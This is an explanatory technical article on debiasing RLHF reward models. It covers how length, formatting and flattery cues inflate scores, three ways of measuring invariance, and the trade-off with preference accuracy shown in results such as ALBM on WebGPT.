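# The trade-off between invariance and preference accuracy in debiased reward models

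## What debiasing changes in a reward model, and what can be lost

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and estimates, as a single number, how good people would judge the answer to be. Developers mainly use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers, developers train the reward model to reproduce those choices, and then they train the language model, usually called the *policy* at this step, to write answers that score highly. A reward model can also pick the highest-scoring of N sampled answers, which is called *best-of-N* and requires no further training.

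Length, bullet points, bold type, hedging and flattery can all raise or lower a reward model's scores. Each of these is a *cue*, a surface feature that the model may use as a sign of quality. *Debiasing* is any change to the data, the training, the internal activations or the final scores that aims to make the model rely less on a named cue. But cues often carry some real information. A long answer to a technical question may be long because it deals with an exception that the short answer missed. Reducing the model's reliance on length may therefore also reduce its agreement with people. How often that happens, and how much agreement is lost, are empirical questions.

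### Training on ranked pairs

The training data consist of triples: a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. Usually a person did the choosing, though some datasets take their labels from upvotes or from another language model. Nobody supplies a target score. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the ranking into something a network can learn from, by assuming that the probability of a choice depends on the difference between two scores:

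$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model gives the rater's choice a 73% probability. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) write the training loss for a pair as $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, which is about 0.31 here. If the two scores are swapped, the probability drops to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss, mostly by raising the scores of chosen answers and lowering those of rejected ones.

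This loss doesn't include the reason an answer won. If longer answers win more often than shorter ones, a bonus for length lowers the loss, and the optimizer doesn't distinguish that bonus from one for being correct.

After debiasing, a reward model is usually tested on *preference accuracy*, the share of held-out pairs on which it scores the preferred answer higher. This measure uses only the sign of each score difference and ignores its size, which also affects policy training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that two reward models can rank every pair identically and still produce different policies.

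### How a mild imbalance becomes a strong preference

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides the standard figures on length. In three open preference datasets, always picking the longer answer would match the label 55.7% of the time on WebGPT (long-form question answering), 59.6% on Stack (technical questions from StackExchange) and 63.1% on RLCD (dialogue). These figures describe small, early training datasets, and not all of them measure human taste. People labelled the WebGPT pairs, but the Stack labels come from upvotes, and in RLCD a language model generated both answers under instructions to write a good one and a bad one.

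Singhal and colleagues then trained reward models on each dataset, sampled eight answers per prompt, and correlated each answer's score with its length. The average correlations were 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, in the same order.

Part of the jump is arithmetic. If two answers differ only in length and raters choose the longer one 60% of the time, the best-fitting score difference under Bradley-Terry is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. This difference reproduces the raters' preference, since $\sigma(0.41)$ is 0.6. But anyone who uses the scores to pick a winner will get the longer answer every time. Policy training has a similar effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse it for answers that endorse a user's false belief. They use the standard result that an ideally trained policy multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the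 answer's score and $\beta$ is the strength of optimization, and then rescales. With a gap of 0.41 and $\beta = 5$, a policy that began with equal shares of long and short answers ends with 88% long ones, even though the reward model fits the raters' choices correctly.

Actual reward models seem to go beyond this. Singhal and colleagues followed individual training pairs over several epochs and found that the model gave the two answers in most pairs nearly equal scores. The pairs it scored with confidence were largely those where the longer answer was labeled as preferred, and its confident mistakes were mostly pairs where it scored the longer answer higher but the shorter one was labeled as preferred. A fairly small set of easy pairs may thus account for much of what the model learns.

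Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, give cleaner evidence because they changed only the training data. They removed every example containing bold type or lists from a preference dataset, then added back a few pairs containing the same answer with and without the formatting, always labelling the formatted version as better. When the added pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the rate at which the reward model favoured bold text rose from 57.5% to 88.0%, and the rate for lists rose from 51.0% to 77.5%. However, the rest of the data contained no formatting and so offered no evidence against the cue, which makes this a harsher test than a 60/40 imbalance spread over a whole dataset.

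A reward model's preference for a cue can even be the opposite of the human one. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs that exaggerate one of five cues (length, list structure, jargon, flattery, vagueness) and collected human votes on them. Averaged over the five, the cue correlated at −0.12 with the human choice and at +0.36 with the choice of a strong reward model. Structure was an exception. In a sample of the training data, annotators had picked the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had structure. People also liked structure on the constructed pairs, about as much as the reward models did, so a strong preference for a cue is not by itself an error.

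### Invariance, and three ways of measuring it

A reward model is *invariant* to a cue if its score stays the same when the cue changes and the content does not. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) apply this to the internal representation from which the model computes its reward, which should not change under a hypothetical intervention on the cue alone. Practical methods achieve this only partly. Ng and colleagues also note that if every rater responds to a spurious feature, it cannot be distinguished from a real element of quality from the data alone, so somebody has to decide which cues the model should ignore.

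The easiest measure to compute is the correlation between reward and cue over a collection of answers, but it can be confounded. If the longer answers in the collection are also more accurate, a model that scores accuracy alone will show a correlation with length. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) compared simple averages with causal estimates on several leading reward models and found that the simple averages gave much larger effects for length. They suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a handful of models, and it fits poorly with the results on injected bias above, but it matters for judging debiased models. One of the models they tested was a debiased version of another. By their causal estimate, its improvement on length was smaller than the simple comparison implied, and it may have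 started to penalize complexity.

A second approach is to rewrite the answer so that only the cue changes, and record the effect on the score. This is nearly exact for formatting. Zhang and colleagues deleted the bold type or the list markers and counted how often the formatted version won, with 50% as the neutral mark. (A win rate ignores the size of the gap, so 0.01 counts the same as 3.) Changing length or tone requires new text, which usually comes from another language model. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses such rewrites as training data, states that ideal textual counterfactuals are intractable and that its own are approximations. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the longer version of a sentence about exercise mentions jogging, cycling and a daily minimum of 30 minutes, all of which the short version omits. A rater or a reward model could reasonably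 prefer the longer one for its content.

Reber and colleagues show how large the resulting error can be. They took film reviews and, in the reviews that began with a vowel, put typos into 30% of the words. They then asked GPT-4o to rewrite every review so that its opening letter changed from vowel to consonant or the reverse. One misspelt review scored −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite began with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, and it scored −5.6. Comparing only these two texts would attribute the two-point difference to the opening letter. To correct for this, they rewrite the text a second time, back to an opening vowel, and compare the two rewrites. The second rewrite also scored −5.6, so the measured effect of the vowel was zero, as it should be. The correction works if rewriting has the same side effects in both directions and if their effect on the score simply adds to that of the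 cue. Researchers must still judge whether a given rewrite is good enough, because no true counterfactual exists to check it against. Even a perfect rewrite test shows only what the reward model does. To learn whether people share the preference, one has to ask them about the same pairs, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with three votes each on 100 pairs per cue.

The third measure uses only whether the model picks the preferred answer in each pair, not the scores it assigns. In an *aligned pair* the cue favours the preferred answer, and in a *conflicting pair* it favours the rejected one. A model that relies on the cue does well on aligned pairs and badly on conflicting ones, so the gap in accuracy indicates reliance. RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies style separately from correctness, provides aligned pairs in its Easy split and conflicting pairs in its Hard split.

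However, the gap can shrink either because accuracy on Hard rises or because accuracy on Easy falls. When Wang and colleagues debiased a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 percentage points and accuracy on Easy fell by 14.0. The gap shrank from about 45 points to 17, and overall accuracy barely changed. Some fall on aligned pairs is expected. If length adds a bonus to the score, the model ranks some aligned pairs correctly despite misjudging their content, and it gets those pairs wrong once the bonus is removed. But accuracy on aligned pairs can also fall because the model has lost knowledge of quality. The gap alone can't show which happened, since even a model that guesses at random has a gap of zero.

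All three measures also depend on the answers in the test. Lamparth and colleagues stress that a model's reliance on a cue depends on the particular set of answers it scores, and a policy under optimization soon writes answers unlike those in the test.

### The families of methods

Published methods intervene at different points between the raw data and the final score.

- Score correction after training leaves the network alone: *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) fits a local regression of reward on length and uses the fitted curve to correct each score.
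- Penalties lower the reward as the answer gets longer, usually while the policy trains.
- Separate length heads give the cue a place of its own in the network; Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, train a small second model to absorb length alongside the main one, and discard it afterwards.
- Counterfactual data add pairs that contradict the cue, as when Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o write the cue into rejected answers and kept those answers as the rejected ones.
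- Reweighted data keep the existing pairs and change how much each one counts in training, which is the approach of Wang and colleagues.
- Edited activations alter the network's internal state as it scores an answer; SteerRM, the method that Wang and colleagues use for comparison, does this without retraining, by means of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split activations into separate features.

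### What can be lost

In an early study by Singhal and colleagues, one way of reducing length bias in a reward model greatly lowered its preference accuracy, while another caused no measured loss. They first balanced the WebGPT data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each size of length difference. The correlation between reward and length went from 0.72 to −0.13, but preference accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. When they instead added pairs that ranked an answer to the prompt above an answer to an unrelated prompt, the correlation halved to 0.35 and accuracy was 62.5%.

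Even the large loss has more than one possible explanation. Balancing discarded training data, which can lower accuracy by itself. The length preference it removed may have reflected something that raters valued. The original 61.5% accuracy may also have come partly from the length cue, since picking the longer answer is right 55.7% of the time on this dataset. Shen and colleagues warn that a reward model can look near-perfect on held-out data when the test pairs contain the same shortcut as the training pairs. The opposite failure is *overcorrection*, in which debiasing removes real information about quality or turns a preference for the cue into a preference against it.

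Evaluating a debiased reward model therefore requires three checks. The first is whether its agreement with human preferences drops on pairs where losing a shortcut can be distinguished from losing the ability to judge quality. The second is whether style-controlled and standard benchmarks differ on whether the model improved. The third is whether the model now relies on another cue instead, a failure that Lamparth and colleagues call bias substitution.

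## Deciding how much length, formatting and tone should count

The held-out pairs that measure preference accuracy usually come from the same annotators as the training pairs. If those annotators tend to prefer longer answers, length predicts their choices about as well in the test set as in the training set, so using length raises a model's accuracy. Relying less on length can therefore lower a model's accuracy, whether the longer answers were better or the annotators were skimming. To interpret a change in accuracy, a reader needs to know how much of it to expect from removing the length cue alone, and how much of the cue was worth keeping.

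### Counting the change in accuracy

Let $p$ be the share of aligned pairs in the test set and $1-p$ the share of conflicting ones. If the model's accuracy is $a$ on aligned pairs and $c$ on conflicting ones, its overall accuracy is $A = pa + (1-p)c$. Debiasing changes the model but leaves the test set alone, so $p$ stays fixed and

$$\Delta A = p\,\Delta a + (1-p)\,\Delta c.$$

Debiasing normally makes $\Delta a$ negative and $\Delta c$ positive. Setting $\Delta A$ to zero gives the break-even share:

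$$p^* = \frac{\Delta c}{\Delta c - \Delta a}.$$

If a hypothetical model's accuracy falls from 85% to 78% on aligned pairs and rises from 45% to 55% on conflicting ones, its overall accuracy stays the same when 10/17, or about 59%, of the pairs are aligned. On a test set with WebGPT's share of longer winners (55.7%), its overall accuracy would rise by 0.5 points. With RLCD's share (63.1%), it would fall by 0.7. One researcher could therefore report a gain in accuracy and another a loss, even though the model behaves identically on each type of pair. Wang and colleagues measured changes of −14.0 points on RM-Bench's Easy pairs and +14.2 on its Hard pairs. Those changes cancel out when just over 50% of pairs are aligned, so on data with 60% aligned pairs they would lower overall accuracy by 2.7 points.

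The identity is only bookkeeping, and it leaves open why the gain and the loss have the sizes they do. A simple picture of the bias helps here. Suppose the model adds a fixed bonus to the longer answer. The bonus settles every pair in which the two content scores lie closer together than the bonus, and on those close calls the model just picks the longer answer. Let $m$ be the share of such pairs. If length predicts the label equally well on all pairs, the biased model gets a fraction $p$ of the close calls right. Without the bonus it decides them on content and gets some fraction $q$ right. Nothing changes on the other pairs, so

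$$\Delta A = m\,(q - p).$$

The invented model above corresponds to $m$ = 17% and $q$ = 59%. Debiasing raises measured accuracy when the model's judgement of content, on its closest calls, is more accurate than the rule "pick the longer answer". Close calls are hard, and a weak model may get barely more than half of them right, so even a mild imbalance in the labels towards longer answers makes the rule difficult for it to beat. A model that judges content better should lose less accuracy from debiasing, or gain some.

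The formula also limits how much of a fall in accuracy the loss of a cue can explain. If the model judges content no worse than chance, $q$ is at least 50%, so the fall can't exceed $p$ − 50%, even if the model had been deciding every pair by length. For WebGPT that limit is 5.7 points. When Singhal and colleagues balanced that dataset by length, accuracy fell by 8.9 points, so on these assumptions at least three points of the fall came from something else, such as the loss of the training pairs they discarded.

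Many pairs don't differ in the cue, especially when the cue is a list or bold type. These pairs need a third term in the identity, with their own share and change in accuracy. Removing only the cue would not change accuracy on them, so a drop suggests that debiasing also removed some of what the model had learned about quality.

### The same labels with three different causes

Suppose annotators choose the longer answer in 60% of the pairs that a reward model can't distinguish by content. A model that favors the longer answer in those pairs will match 60% of the labels, while one that ignores length will match only 50%. Whether that ten-point loss matters depends on why the annotators preferred longer answers.

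The preference may be pure annotator error. Suppose the longer answer is better half the time, but annotators pick it without reading on one pair in five. This would produce the 60% preference for longer answers. A model that stops using length would then lose ten points of agreement with the annotators across these pairs, but its choices would be no worse.

Length may instead carry information about quality. In that case, many of the prompts asked for detail, the longer answer was better 60% of the time, and the annotators' labels reflected this. Measured accuracy again falls by ten points, but now the model picks the worse answer more often.

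The usual case is probably a mixture of real quality differences and annotator bias. If the longer answer is better 55% of the time and annotators pick it by reflex on one pair in nine, they again choose it 60% of the time. A score difference of 0.41 fits these labels, but the difference that fits actual quality is $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20. Removing the length bonus completely then misses the correct value by about as much as leaving it alone.

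Nothing in the labels distinguishes these situations, as Ng and colleagues warned. The answer also depends on which other features one considers. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the expected true quality doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other listed features are known, and structurally relevant otherwise. Length may count as relevant only because it is a proxy for thoroughness, which isn't listed.

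A single bonus is also the same for every prompt, but a request for a full walkthrough and a yes-or-no question call for different lengths. A correction that fits their average may be wrong for both. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) cites Bu and colleagues (2025) as observing that methods for removing length bias often overcorrect.

For length, one can at least separate the number of words from what they contribute. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) treats the quality a judge sees in an answer as the sum of two parts. *Desirability* covers correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and doesn't depend on length. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the answer, which grows with length and is measured by conditional entropy, roughly how hard the text is to predict from the prompt.

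They tested the split by changing one part at a time. Pasting GPT-4's answer three times in a row tripled its length without adding information, and the pasted version won less than half its comparisons with the original. Answers that GPT-4 wrote to be long and full of loosely related details also lost to the originals, with about the same entropy. When they asked only for more or less detail, the detailed answers beat the originals and the originals beat the concise ones. On this evidence, the judge favoured longer answers because they usually contained more information, rather than for their length itself.

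But the judge in these experiments was GPT-4, so the results describe one language model's preferences, not necessarily people's. Entropy is also a poor measure of useful information, since an irrelevant digression is hard to predict too. Hu and colleagues count digressions as undesirable, which makes the two parts less independent than the definitions suggest. The experiments still offer a useful way to test a reward model. Preferring the pasted answer would be an error under any theory of quality, but preferring the detailed one might be correct, and a length penalty lowers the score of both.

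Fein and colleagues accept a reward model that treats long and short answers differently, as long as verbosity alone never makes it prefer a wrong answer to a right one. They tested this on grade-school maths problems with three answers each: a concise correct one (171 words on average), a wrong one (184 words) and a verbose correct one (477 words). By their standard, a model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose. An older model built on DeBERTa preferred the correct answer more often when it was verbose. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, preferred the correct answer less often when it was verbose, and sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over it.

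For tone, they want a confident correct answer to score at least as high as a hedged correct one, followed by a hedged wrong answer and then a confident wrong one. All five models they tested preferred confident wrong answers to hedged wrong ones, which reverses the last part of this order. A debiasing method that made scores completely insensitive to hedging would come closer to the target, but would still miss it because it would score confident and hedged wrong answers equally. Both standards need questions with known answers, and much of what people ask an assistant has none.

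### What people prefer when only the cue changes

For open-ended questions, the remaining option is to collect human votes on pairs of responses that differ in little besides the cue, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for five cues. They built the pairs with the double rewriting that Reber and colleagues proposed. Crowdworkers in the United States and the United Kingdom judged the pairs for four of the cues. The pairs for the fifth, vagueness, concerned research on language processing, and three of the researchers judged them, which is a weakness because they knew what the study was about.

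The crowdworkers preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while four open reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference data, scored it higher in 60.1% on average. The crowdworkers preferred the version with more jargon in 20.9% of pairs, and the models scored it higher in 47.5%. The models also scored the vaguer answer higher about 61% of the time. For both jargon and vagueness, their rankings differed from the human majority's on more than half the pairs. People and models largely agreed on structure, with both favoring the structured version in about 90% of pairs.

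The reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, but their choices differed from people's on 40.6% of pairs. A reward model can therefore favor a cue as often as people do and still favor it on the wrong pairs.

The human votes on some cues were noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues count a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, and the average for length was 71.9%, so only about one length pair in six was unanimous. Three coin flips would all match one time in four, although a "tie" vote may count as dissent here, which would make unanimity by chance less likely. The overall lean against longer answers looks solid enough, since the longer answer won in only about 30 of 89 usable pairs. But the majority vote on any single pair is weak evidence of which answer people prefer, and no reward model could match such labels very often.

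They then tried to correct the models with 500 to 1,000 counterfactual training pairs per cue. The table gives the resulting changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Cue | How often the model picks the version with the cue | How often the model disagrees with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
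| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

After the correction, the models agreed with people more often on vagueness and jargon. On length, they came closer to the human rate but hardly gained in agreement on individual pairs, roughly as expected from labels this noisy. Disagreement rose on structure and flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, because the models had started at or below the human rate and the training pushed them further down. That explanation is plausible, but the intervals for both increases include zero, and 100 pairs per cue are too few to confirm a rise of four points. Average scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, barely changed.

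These votes alone don't determine how much flattery should count. People chose the flattering answer about half the time, but a developer may still want flattery to count for nothing, or against an answer, because of what they think the assistant should be like. That developer should expect lower agreement with annotators who enjoy being flattered, and shouldn't count the drop as damage.

### Whether a cost is necessary

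Removing a cue that has no bearing on quality need not make the model worse at recognising quality. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) show this in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* for a simplified case of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on ranked pairs with a Bradley-Terry loss. The argument also applies to a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features.

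They divide the features into causal ones, which determine quality, and spurious ones. Their two main assumptions are that people's preferences stay the same when a spurious feature changes and the causal ones don't, and that score differences are much smaller than 1, so that a straight line can replace the curve $\sigma$.

With one feature of each kind, the result fits on a line. Let $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ be the average amounts by which the chosen answer exceeds the rejected one in the causal and the spurious feature. Let $A$ and $B$ be the averages of the squared differences, and $C$ the average of their product. Up to a common factor, training on unlimited data gives the weights

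$$\theta_s = \frac{A\mu_s - C\mu_c}{AB - C^2}, \qquad \theta_c = \frac{B\mu_c - C\mu_s}{AB - C^2}.$$

The spurious weight $\theta_s$ has two sources. Chosen answers may have more of the cue on average ($\mu_s$), or the cue may be correlated with content ($C$). Neither shrinks as the dataset grows, so adding pairs from the same source doesn't remove the weight. Moya and colleagues conclude that training gives the cue some weight except in special cases. The exception is when the two terms cancel, which requires the cue's average advantage to be exactly what its correlation with content would produce. This happens, for example, if raters follow Bradley-Terry on content alone and the model represents all the content they respond to. So when a real reward model keeps a weight on length, we should suspect that raters respond to length or that length is standing in for content the model doesn't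 represent.

To fix this, they add *ties*, pairs of equally good answers that differ in the cue, and label the winner at random. Suppose the model scores one answer in a tie higher by 1. Depending on the random label, the loss is 0.31 or 1.31, as before, and averages 0.81. If the model scores both answers equally, the loss is 0.69 either way. Training therefore shrinks the difference in scores, and because the two answers have the same content, it can do so only by reducing the weight on the cue.

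In the formulas, ties raise $B$ and don't change the other quantities. With $A = B = 1$, $C = 0.3$, $\mu_c = 0.5$ and $\mu_s = 0.3$, the weight on the cue is 0.16 and the weight on content is 0.45. If ties raise $B$ to 2, the weight on the cue falls to 0.08 and the weight on content rises slightly, to 0.48.

Moya and colleagues prove that adding ties makes the model rely less on the cue, and that this tightens a bound on the harm if the cue's link with quality later changes. They show only experimentally that preference accuracy holds up on the original distribution. With unlimited data, the weights learned without ties already minimise the loss on that distribution, so adding ties can't lower that loss.

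The experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to choose the better of two hotels. Quality depended on attributes such as price, distance and rating. Building age, lobby size and number of employees had no effect on quality but were strongly correlated with it in the training data. With ties, accuracy barely changed on pairs like those in training, going from 92.3% to 92.4%. It rose from 74.0% to 82.9% on pairs without the correlation, and from 64.2% to 86.7% on pairs where the correlation was reversed.

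The model's input includes everything that makes one hotel better than the other, so it doesn't need lobby size, and its content judgement $q$ can be high even on close calls. A reward model that compares two essays has less complete information about their quality. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that real preference data entangle causal and spurious factors, and they leave tests on natural data for later work.

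The invariance assumption is the most likely to fail. If a user asks for detail, changing an answer's length changes its quality, and there may be no long and short answers with the same content. The assumption that score differences are small is also doubtful for a trained reward model, although ties helped in the neural-network experiments too, where the linear theory doesn't strictly apply.

Someone also has to identify the ties, and an annotator who habitually favours length will call two answers equal when the longer one is slightly worse. Training on such ties preserves that preference. In the comments on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post presenting the work to a wider audience, its writers accept that the method can't take a model beyond the best judgement available for identifying ties. It can still reduce reliance on whatever misleads a hastier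 judge. Even genuine ties vary in value. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in the linear case, training on a tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally, and that some ties increase reliance on spurious features.

The post also compares ties with pairs that always place the cue on the losing side, which is how Bharadwaj and colleagues built their training data. Training on such pairs keeps pushing the model away from the cue, and enough of them can turn a preference into an aversion, whereas training on ties with random labels stops at indifference. Indifference may be close enough to what people want for jargon, but it would be an overcorrection for list structure, which people preferred in about nine out of ten pairs.

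## Measuring agreement with held-out human preferences before and after

Preference accuracy measures agreement with whoever or whatever labelled the test pairs. In many published tests, the labels came from another language model or an answer key. A debiased reward model can match those labels as well as before and still agree less with people, so the first thing to check in a claim of "no loss" is where the labels came from.

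### Who labelled the test pairs

Strictly, a held-out human preference is a person's choice between two answers in a pair that the reward model never trained on. Annotators made these comparisons for WebGPT, OpenAssistant (a corpus of assistant conversations that people wrote and ranked) and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) data. The widely used rm-static dataset is a large subset of HH.

Arena votes also count as held-out human preferences. On Chatbot Arena and the French site Compar:IA, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that Frick and colleagues published in 2024, measures agreement with people only in the part made of Chatbot Arena votes. The other part is made of questions with checkable answers.

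The Stack labels are a borderline case of human preference. They come from upvotes by StackExchange users, but those users voted on answers one at a time, and answers posted early had longer to collect votes. The RLCD labels involved no human choice. AlpacaFarm's simulated preferences, which Singhal and colleagues used to compare policies, come from 12 "annotators" built on OpenAI's models. The labels in RM-Bench and in Fein and colleagues' maths problems are based on correctness. Fein and colleagues used a linear probe to find a direction in the network's activations that tracks length, then removed it. They report that this closed the length gap without degrading baseline accuracy. The result is encouraging for tasks with right answers, but it doesn't show whether people would agree with the corrected model as often as with the original.

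Human votes can carry the cue too. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of Compar:IA, estimates how much by extending the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\ln\frac{P(A\text{ wins})}{P(B\text{ wins})} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k\,(s_{A,k} - s_{B,k}).$$

Here $\theta$ is a rating for each language model, $s_k$ is a presentation feature of the answer, such as its length, and $\gamma_k$ is the weight that best fits the votes. A positive $\gamma$ for length means that voters tend to prefer the longer answer, after accounting for the two models' general strength. Content can confound this weight, as it can a raw correlation. But an evaluator could fit the same regression to a reward model's choices on the same pairs, before and after debiasing, and see whether the reward model's $\gamma$ moves towards the voters' value or past it.

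### How large a test has to be

Suppose both versions of a reward model score the same $n$ pairs. On most pairs both are right or both are wrong, and these pairs contribute nothing to the change in accuracy. Let $g$ be the share that only the debiased model gets right and $l$ the share that only the original gets right. Then the change is $\Delta A = g - l$, the share of pairs on which exactly one model is right is $d = g + l$, and the standard error is

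$$\text{SE}(\Delta A) = \sqrt{\frac{d - (\Delta A)^2}{n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

With 2,000 pairs and $d = 0.10$, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends about 1.4 points either way. Treating the two accuracies as independent, at around 70% each, would roughly double the standard error to 1.4 points, so the pair-by-pair results are worth keeping.

Papers seldom report $d$. When they report accuracy separately for aligned and conflicting pairs, though, a reader can work out a minimum. If accuracy falls by 25 points on aligned pairs, the two models must differ on at least 25% of those pairs. With $p$ again the aligned share, and $\Delta a$ and $\Delta c$ the changes on aligned and conflicting pairs,

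$$d \geq p\,|\Delta a| + (1-p)\,|\Delta c|.$$

Strong debiasing flips the model's choice on many pairs, some into agreement with the human label and some out of it. This raises $d$ and makes the net change harder to measure. It is easier to show that a method does no damage when it barely alters the model.

The formula accounts only for chance in which pairs ended up in the test set. Training the same reward model again with a different random seed would also change its accuracy, and accounting for that requires repeated training runs. The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, which fails when several pairs share a prompt. Resampling whole prompts instead of single pairs corrects for this.

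### Balancing, two heads and an adaptive weight on WebGPT

Most debiasing methods are designed to remove any correlation between reward and length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes one such method but concedes that human preferences may depend on length, partly because users sometimes ask for long answers. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) build on this objection in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, arguing that methods lose accuracy when they suppress length equally on every prompt.

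They tested the argument on WebGPT with reward models built on Vicuna-7B, an open language model. One model was trained on length-balanced data, following Singhal and colleagues. Another used the two-head design from *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), in which the network produces a length score and a quality score from the same internal features. Training pushes the length score to correlate with the number of tokens and the quality score not to, and it penalises overlap between the two sets of output weights. The length score is then discarded.

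Bu and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation (ALBM), keeps both scores. A third head reads only the prompt and sets how much length should count:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + w(x)\,\ell(x,y),$$

where $q$ is the quality score, $\ell$ the length score and $w$ the weight for that prompt.

The ordinary reward model matched 62.2% of the annotators' choices, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with length. Balancing lowered accuracy to 59.1% and the correlation to −0.11. The two-head model had an accuracy of 57.9% and a correlation of −0.07, while ALBM had an accuracy of 63.2% and a correlation of −0.02.

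Bu and colleagues also report failure rates on "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" data. They sorted the pairs by which answer won, not by what the prompt called for. A pair counted as length-neutral if the shorter answer won and as length-sensitive otherwise, so length-neutral pairs are conflicting pairs and length-sensitive pairs are aligned pairs. Even a question that called for one sentence would count as length-sensitive if its annotator picked the longer answer.

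On the aligned pairs, the ordinary model failed 19.5% of the time. Balancing raised this to 44.3% and the two-head design to 45.1%. On the conflicting pairs, failures fell from 64.2% to 37.2% with balancing and 39.1% with the two-head design. Both debiased models were more accurate when the shorter answer had won than when the longer one had. Together with the slightly negative correlations, this suggests that they overcorrected and began to favour short answers.

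Assuming that about 59% of the test pairs are aligned reproduces all four overall accuracies to within roughly half a point. The accounting identity from the previous section then explains most of the loss. On a test with equal numbers of aligned and conflicting pairs, the balanced model would have gained about 1.0 point over the ordinary one, and the two-head model would have lost 0.3. The two methods lost accuracy mainly because they benefited less from annotators' preference, justified or not, for longer answers.

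The overall losses for the two-head and balanced models look larger than chance would explain, although Bu and colleagues don't state the size of their test split. WebGPT has 19,600 pairs, so a tenth of it would be about 2,000. The split accuracies imply that $d$ was at least 0.25 for both older methods, which gives a standard error of at least 1.1 points on a test of that size. If $d$ is close to its minimum, the two-head model's loss of 4.3 points would be nearly four standard errors, and the balanced model's loss of 3.2 points nearly three.

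ALBM's gain of 0.95 points over the ordinary model is less certain. The minimum $d$ for this comparison is about 0.14, which gives a standard error of at least 0.8 points. ALBM's lead of 5.3 points over the two-head model is much more certain.

ALBM failed on 30.5% of aligned pairs, so it recovered more than half of the accuracy the other two methods had lost there. Its failure rate was still 11 points above the ordinary model's, which is too large a gap to call minimal, as Bu and colleagues do. On conflicting pairs it failed 46.6% of the time, worse than the other two methods. It was therefore 16 points more accurate on aligned pairs than on conflicting ones, even though its reward has almost no correlation with length overall. This can happen because the correlation pools answers to different prompts. A model may score the longer answer higher within many pairs while giving lower scores,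 on average, to answers to prompts that tend to get long answers.

ALBM did not beat the ordinary model in every test. On rm-static, it scored 65.1% against the ordinary model's 63.4%. It scored 1.7 points lower on Stack, and on WebGPT it scored 1.2 points lower when built on Llama-3-8B and 0.3 lower when built on Vicuna-13B. In each of these tests it still beat balancing and the two-head design. I see ALBM mainly as a way to remove much of the length preference with less loss of accuracy than those two methods, since it beat the ordinary model in only two of five comparisons.

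Some separate evidence suggests that the prompt-dependent weight works as intended. Bu and colleagues took pairs of answers from four Reddit forums, on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. They lengthened the chosen answer and shortened the rejected one, then did the opposite, and used the difference in accuracy to measure how much a model relied on length. Across the forums, ALBM's reliance on length followed the correlation between human ratings and length more closely than the other models' did. Four forums is a small sample, but this test varies the kind of question, unlike the failure rates.

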